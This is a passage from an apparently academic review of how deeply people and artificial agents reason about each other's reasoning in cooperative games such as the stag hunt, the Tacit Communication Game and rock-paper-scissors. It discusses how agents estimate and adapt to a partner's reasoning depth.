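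In the first simulation, two hunters started at position 1 on a line of 16 positions, with the rabbit at position 4 and the stag at position 12. Identifying a partner's order took about 60 moves, because a hunter heading for the rabbit at first looks just like one heading for the stag. In another simulation, where both hunters adapted, each worked out the other's order after about 20 moves. From order 4 upwards, the hunters behaved almost identically, so no number of moves would have separated those orders with much confidence.

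Six people then hunted in a maze with two kinds of computer partner. The order-1 partner went for a rabbit unless both hunters were close to the stag. The order-5 partner chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Catching the stag earned both hunters 20 points, while a rabbit earned 10 points for whoever caught it. Each person played 40 rounds, changing partner every ten.

Yoshida and colleagues found that a model in which people kept updating their estimate of the partner explained their choices better than one in which they stuck to a single order. In the best-fitting model, people could recognise partners up to order 5. This is weak evidence that people reason that deeply, because the study pooled data from only six people and neighbouring high orders are hard to tell apart.

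They also point out that a player who reasons very little but values the partner's winnings could behave the same way. In a common-payoff game, that explanation adds nothing because the partner's winnings are already the player's own. But a team reasoner would also head for the stag without predicting anything.

### Inventing a signal together

Depth can matter in a different way when players have to invent a code. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated such a game, played on a grid of nine tiles, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. The Sender knows where both players' tokens should end up, but the Receiver doesn't. The Sender moves first and can communicate only through the path its token takes. Afterwards, both learn whether they succeeded, but the Receiver never learns what the right tile was.

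Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left to indicate tile 3, and the Receiver goes to tile 6. An order-0 Sender treats the Receiver as a machine and learns by trial what each path makes it do, so it concludes that this path means "go to tile 6". An order-0 Receiver concludes the opposite, that the path means any tile except 6.

An order-1 player can avoid this by considering what it would have done in the other's place. For example, if the pair already has a working signal for one tile, an order-1 Receiver can infer that a new signal probably means a different tile.

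In the simulations, first- and second-order reasoning could help pairs establish a code faster, but the benefit depended on whether the Sender or the Receiver used it, and some pairs did better at lower orders. An agent for such a task would therefore have to match its depth to its role as well as its partner. In an earlier experiment that de Weerd and colleagues describe, pairs of people succeeded in over 95 per cent of the simpler trials, in which both tokens had the same shape, but the experiment did not measure their depth of reasoning.

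### When the person adapts too

All these methods work best if the partner keeps reasoning at one depth, but people often adjust to the player they face. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, had 86 people play versions of rock-paper-scissors against artificial opponents of levels 0, 1 and 2. A level-0 opponent tended to repeat its recent choices. The opponent's level stayed the same for 40 rounds and could then change without warning.

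About 80 per cent of people adapted successfully to all three levels, although they scored less against deeper opponents. They differed widely in how much evidence they needed before adapting. In a separate check, people couldn't tell these opponents from human ones.

Other experiments found the same tendency. *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* (Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge) used a 24-number variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a player scores by choosing the number one above the opponent's. People who knew they were playing second- and third-order agents used up to fourth-order reasoning. *Negotiating with other minds* reports that people used second-order reasoning in negotiations when their trading partner was capable of it. Players' interests conflicted at least partly in these games, so they had a reason to stay a step ahead that people may lack when cooperating.

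An agent can allow for such changes by giving more weight to recent moves. The players that Veltman and colleagues programmed keep a confidence c in each higher order and update it after every round:

c := (1 − λ)c + λ if the prediction was right, and (1 − λ)c if it was wrong.

With λ = 0.2, an agent that was certain of its partner's order drops below 50 per cent confidence after four wrong predictions in a row. An agent that weights all past rounds equally could need as many rounds to revise its estimate as it took to form it. However, forgetting also means that a few odd moves by a steady partner can mislead the agent.

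Faster updating doesn't solve the problem of two players adjusting at once, as the Follow-the-Leader pairs did. One solution is for the agent to stop adapting for a while and let the person adapt to it. The rock-paper-scissors results make this plausible, since most people worked out an opponent whose level stayed fixed. However, nobody in those experiments was trying to cooperate. This approach also might not suit everyone. In a stag hunt described in *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents*, people with more autistic traits cooperated less with an agent that modelled its partner and more with one that picked its prey at random and stuck to it.

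### Setting the mixture from measured depths

If designers knew what share of an agent's future users reason at each level in a particular task, they could use those shares as the agent's starting probabilities and as its mixture of training partners. The systems described so far do this only loosely. Li and colleagues used experiments with people to choose the two levels their car should consider, but gave them equal probability. The cognitive hierarchy that Cui and colleagues trained in Hanabi used an average level of 2, close to the economists' estimates, but its levels are not steps of human reasoning.

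Researchers could measure the share of people at each level by having them play the task itself with agents of known depth. They would need enough rounds to tell the levels apart, and they would need to separate each person's first moves from later ones, since people may change depth to suit the agent. To test whether the measurement helps, they could train one agent with the measured mixture and another with equal shares, then pair both with new people. The measured mixture should help most in short games and first encounters, because an agent that updates during play soon corrects a slightly wrong starting point.

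Many people may not fit any level, a problem that Fukushima and Puphal encountered with human Hanabi players. An estimator that considers only levels 1 and 2 has to assign everyone to one of them. If someone makes a move that a level-1 player would make 2 per cent of the time and a level-2 player 1 per cent of the time, the estimator shifts towards level 1, although neither level explains the move.

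A designer can guard against this by adding a third possibility, a partner who follows some unknown rule. Suppose the agent initially gives this possibility a probability of 10 per cent and assumes that such a partner is equally likely to choose any of ten available moves. After that one unlikely move, the probability of an unknown rule rises to about 41 per cent. The agent could then fall back on actions that work with almost anyone, such as hints that are useful even when taken literally.
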